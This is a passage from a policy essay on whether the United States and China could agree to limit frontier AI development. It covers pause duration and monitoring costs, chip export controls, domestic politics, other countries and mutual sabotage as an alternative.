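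A leader and a follower will usually want different limits. Suppose the leader has trained a model with 10²⁷ operations and the follower one with 10²⁶. An agreement to stop there would preserve the leader's advantage, while a common ceiling of 10²⁷ would let the follower catch up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China supports international controls because it is behind and plans to cheat, knowing that American law would force American companies to comply. Being behind is a plausible motive. The claim that China plans to cheat is a guess about its intentions, although the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that states do sometimes sign arms control treaties and then violate them.

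Daley observes that a leader who expects to win a lasting advantage has no reason to accept even monitoring. He thinks the two countries are more likely to agree on a weaker bargain, to warn each other about large training runs without limiting them. This would suit both if neither expected a temporary lead to become permanent.

The gap between leader and follower also affects how long a pause could last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets about 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. During a joint pause, the leader would therefore have roughly 12 months to detect and respond to a secret restart by the follower.

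But both countries would keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. After two years the follower would have 16 times the compute and could do research four times as fast, so it would need less than six months to catch up. Each side needs more monitoring when it has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which Gan uses as a test, includes a five-year pause.

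These numbers are assumptions, and Gan counts only the cost of running the monitoring, not the secrets it reveals. The direction of the result is more reliable than the date, and it suggests that a long pause would also have to limit how many chips countries add.

### Slowing AI while holding China back

Gan also finds that some domestic rules that slow only the leader can raise global risk if the follower keeps racing. Chip controls partly address this because they slow the follower too. Amodei's September plan to slow frontier AI therefore asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres outside China.

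China's commerce ministry replied that Amodei's essay was more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony", treating a chief executive's personal views as if they were American policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made the better objection that Amodei accepts that slowing AI will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to widen America's lead first. Soviet critics made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

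In November the US government adopted a measure close to one of Amodei's requests. Companies now need a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (see the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The timing may have been a coincidence, but the rule gave new evidence to anyone in Beijing who already thought that American talk of safety was a cover for containment.

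Chip controls therefore make it safer for America to slow down but harder to persuade China to do the same. The United States could offer to sell China chips that report how they are used, in exchange for limits that both countries can check. That would give Beijing a reason to agree, but it would also shrink the American lead that Amodei wants to protect.

### Disagreement about the danger

Trump told reporters in July that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (Greminger, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, 2026). Xi called for measures to prevent AI risks on 16 July, the same day the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. In September, the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described the United States and China as racing to build stronger models while expressing concern about them. These statements and actions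 don't show whether either government fears AI enough to give anything up.

Greminger thinks a shared wish to survive may be enough for states to cooperate, and cites recent agreements on cybercrime and the oceans as evidence that divided states can do so. But those agreements did not require any state to give up a possible military advantage. Arms control is a closer precedent, and an analysis in War on the Rocks found that it has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. So hostility between Washington and Beijing does not rule out a deal, provided both see the same danger.

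Some experts deny that the danger calls for a treaty. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades because organisations change slowly, and they would rather make society resilient than try to stop the technology from spreading. A government that agreed with them would see little reason to accept limits, even if inspections were perfect.

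Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that hospitals and law firms will adopt AI slowly. The argument is weaker for AI companies, which adopt their own models immediately and now use them to write most of their code. The July break-in at Hugging Face also did not require the wider economy to adopt AI first. But Hugging Face repaired its systems, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience, so the incident does not settle the argument.

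Others accept that AI is dangerous but think a race is safer than a pact. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during the long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AI that matches people at most tasks, and that a faster, more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, replies in the same collection that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. The collection's editors wonder whether competitors would be open with each other, which is the weak point in Kreps's argument. If openness reduces the danger, states could also agree to it without going faster.

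Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China access to the technology. They say that treaties with Germany after the First World War and with the Soviet Union restrained only the side that kept its word, and that AI agreements are impossible to verify. But denying China chips requires knowing where the world's chips are, and treaty inspectors would need the same information. If the United States can track chips well enough to keep them from China, it could also verify compliance with much of a treaty.

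### Money and politics at home

Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. If a pause cut the value of those shares by 30%, the whole market would fall by 12% even if nothing else changed. Voters would notice the loss in their savings within days but would never see the disaster the pause had prevented.

Companies and investors also spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, supports candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who has since called for shared limits on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports regulation, but opponents of regulation started with much more money.

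A treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators can block one. They could do so without openly opposing safety. Daley expects opponents to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement is unverifiable, as opponents of a nuclear test ban did with explosions in underground caverns. Congress has also been slow to act on its own. Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June that the federal government had resisted US states' initiatives and left the problem to Congress, and that there was little sign of an arms control agreement on AI.

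A president can make an international agreement without the Senate, but the next president can withdraw from it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Chinese leaders therefore have to consider whether the United States will keep an agreement after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

Changes of leadership can also help. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that the uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. This argument fits Gorbachev's rise before the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear bombs as white rule was ending. But nobody can plan for such a change, and an agreement that depends on one leader may not outlast that leader.

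### Countries outside the race

If the United States and China agreed on limits, more than 190 other countries would have to decide whether to join. Many fear being shut out. Hatz notes that plans based on a "club" of advanced states could deepen global inequality. Critics say the same of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One plan in her review, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", tries to avoid deepening inequality. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

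Sharing technology has its own dangers. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Letting other countries use finished AI models is safer than giving them chips, because the supplier can cut off access. Governments that want to be independent of Washington and Beijing will dislike this arrangement for the same reason.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, offer these countries more independence. Moonshot released Kimi K3 this way in late July, and nobody can withdraw it. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that such models are catching up with frontier models in hacking, which leaves defenders only a short time to prepare. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the finding is the institute's. A treaty could not undo such releases,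 but it could still prevent the training of stronger models, since few countries have enough chips.

Smaller states could also write rules without the great powers. AMC Insights (2026) recommends this for autonomous weapons, modeled on the campaign that produced the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. Willing countries set a deadline and vote, so no single government can block the text. The ban has damaged the reputation of countries that use cluster bombs, even some that never signed. The method is weaker for frontier AI, because most of the countries likely to sign have no frontier models to give up.

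### Sabotage as an alternative

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", each would threaten to sabotage the other's bid for superintelligence. The idea is attractive because it does not require trust, inspectors or a Senate vote.

It requires each government to judge correctly how close its rival is to superintelligence. A government that waits too long gains nothing, and one that panics may start a war over a harmless project. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let any country safely disarm a nuclear rival, because the rival could hide and move its weapons.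 Leaders who believed him would be less afraid of losing the AI race, but those who didn't might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never likely.

Mueller also doubts that threats of retaliation would always deter sabotage. A country can easily deny a small attack, and it may not believe a threat to answer one with great force. A country that is losing the race may be willing to accept damage to its own data centres if it can do worse damage to the leader's. Keeping data centres vulnerable to sabotage also conflicts with good security, because the defences that prevent theft of a dangerous model make sabotage harder too.

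The threat of attack would be more useful if it backed an agreement. If states declared their data centres and agreed on limits, each side would know which projects could provoke an attack. Otherwise they would have to guess, and the steady progress that worries most campaigners might never look enough like a sudden bid for superintelligence to provoke one.

### Which obstacles campaigners can change

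Campaigners can do the most to reduce disagreement about the danger and to overcome domestic political obstacles, at least in democracies. They can brief senators, publicise who pays for election campaigns and give a president some political cover for an unpopular decision. They have far less influence in Beijing, where private talks between scientists are probably the best channel. If campaigners convinced only Washington, American leaders would fear AI more but would still expect China to race.

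Advocates can also make inspection cheaper and less intrusive by lobbying for research funding and for AI data centres that are separate from military ones. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from about 19 months to 32, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement. Advocates can ask American officials not to present safety measures as a way to beat China, and press for other countries to share in the benefits.

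Campaigners cannot stop armies and companies from using the same chips, or make it safe for a government to reveal military secrets to a rival. They also have little control over the size of the American lead in AI. If that lead shrinks, the United States will have less to lose from a shared limit, but both sides will have less time to respond to cheating.
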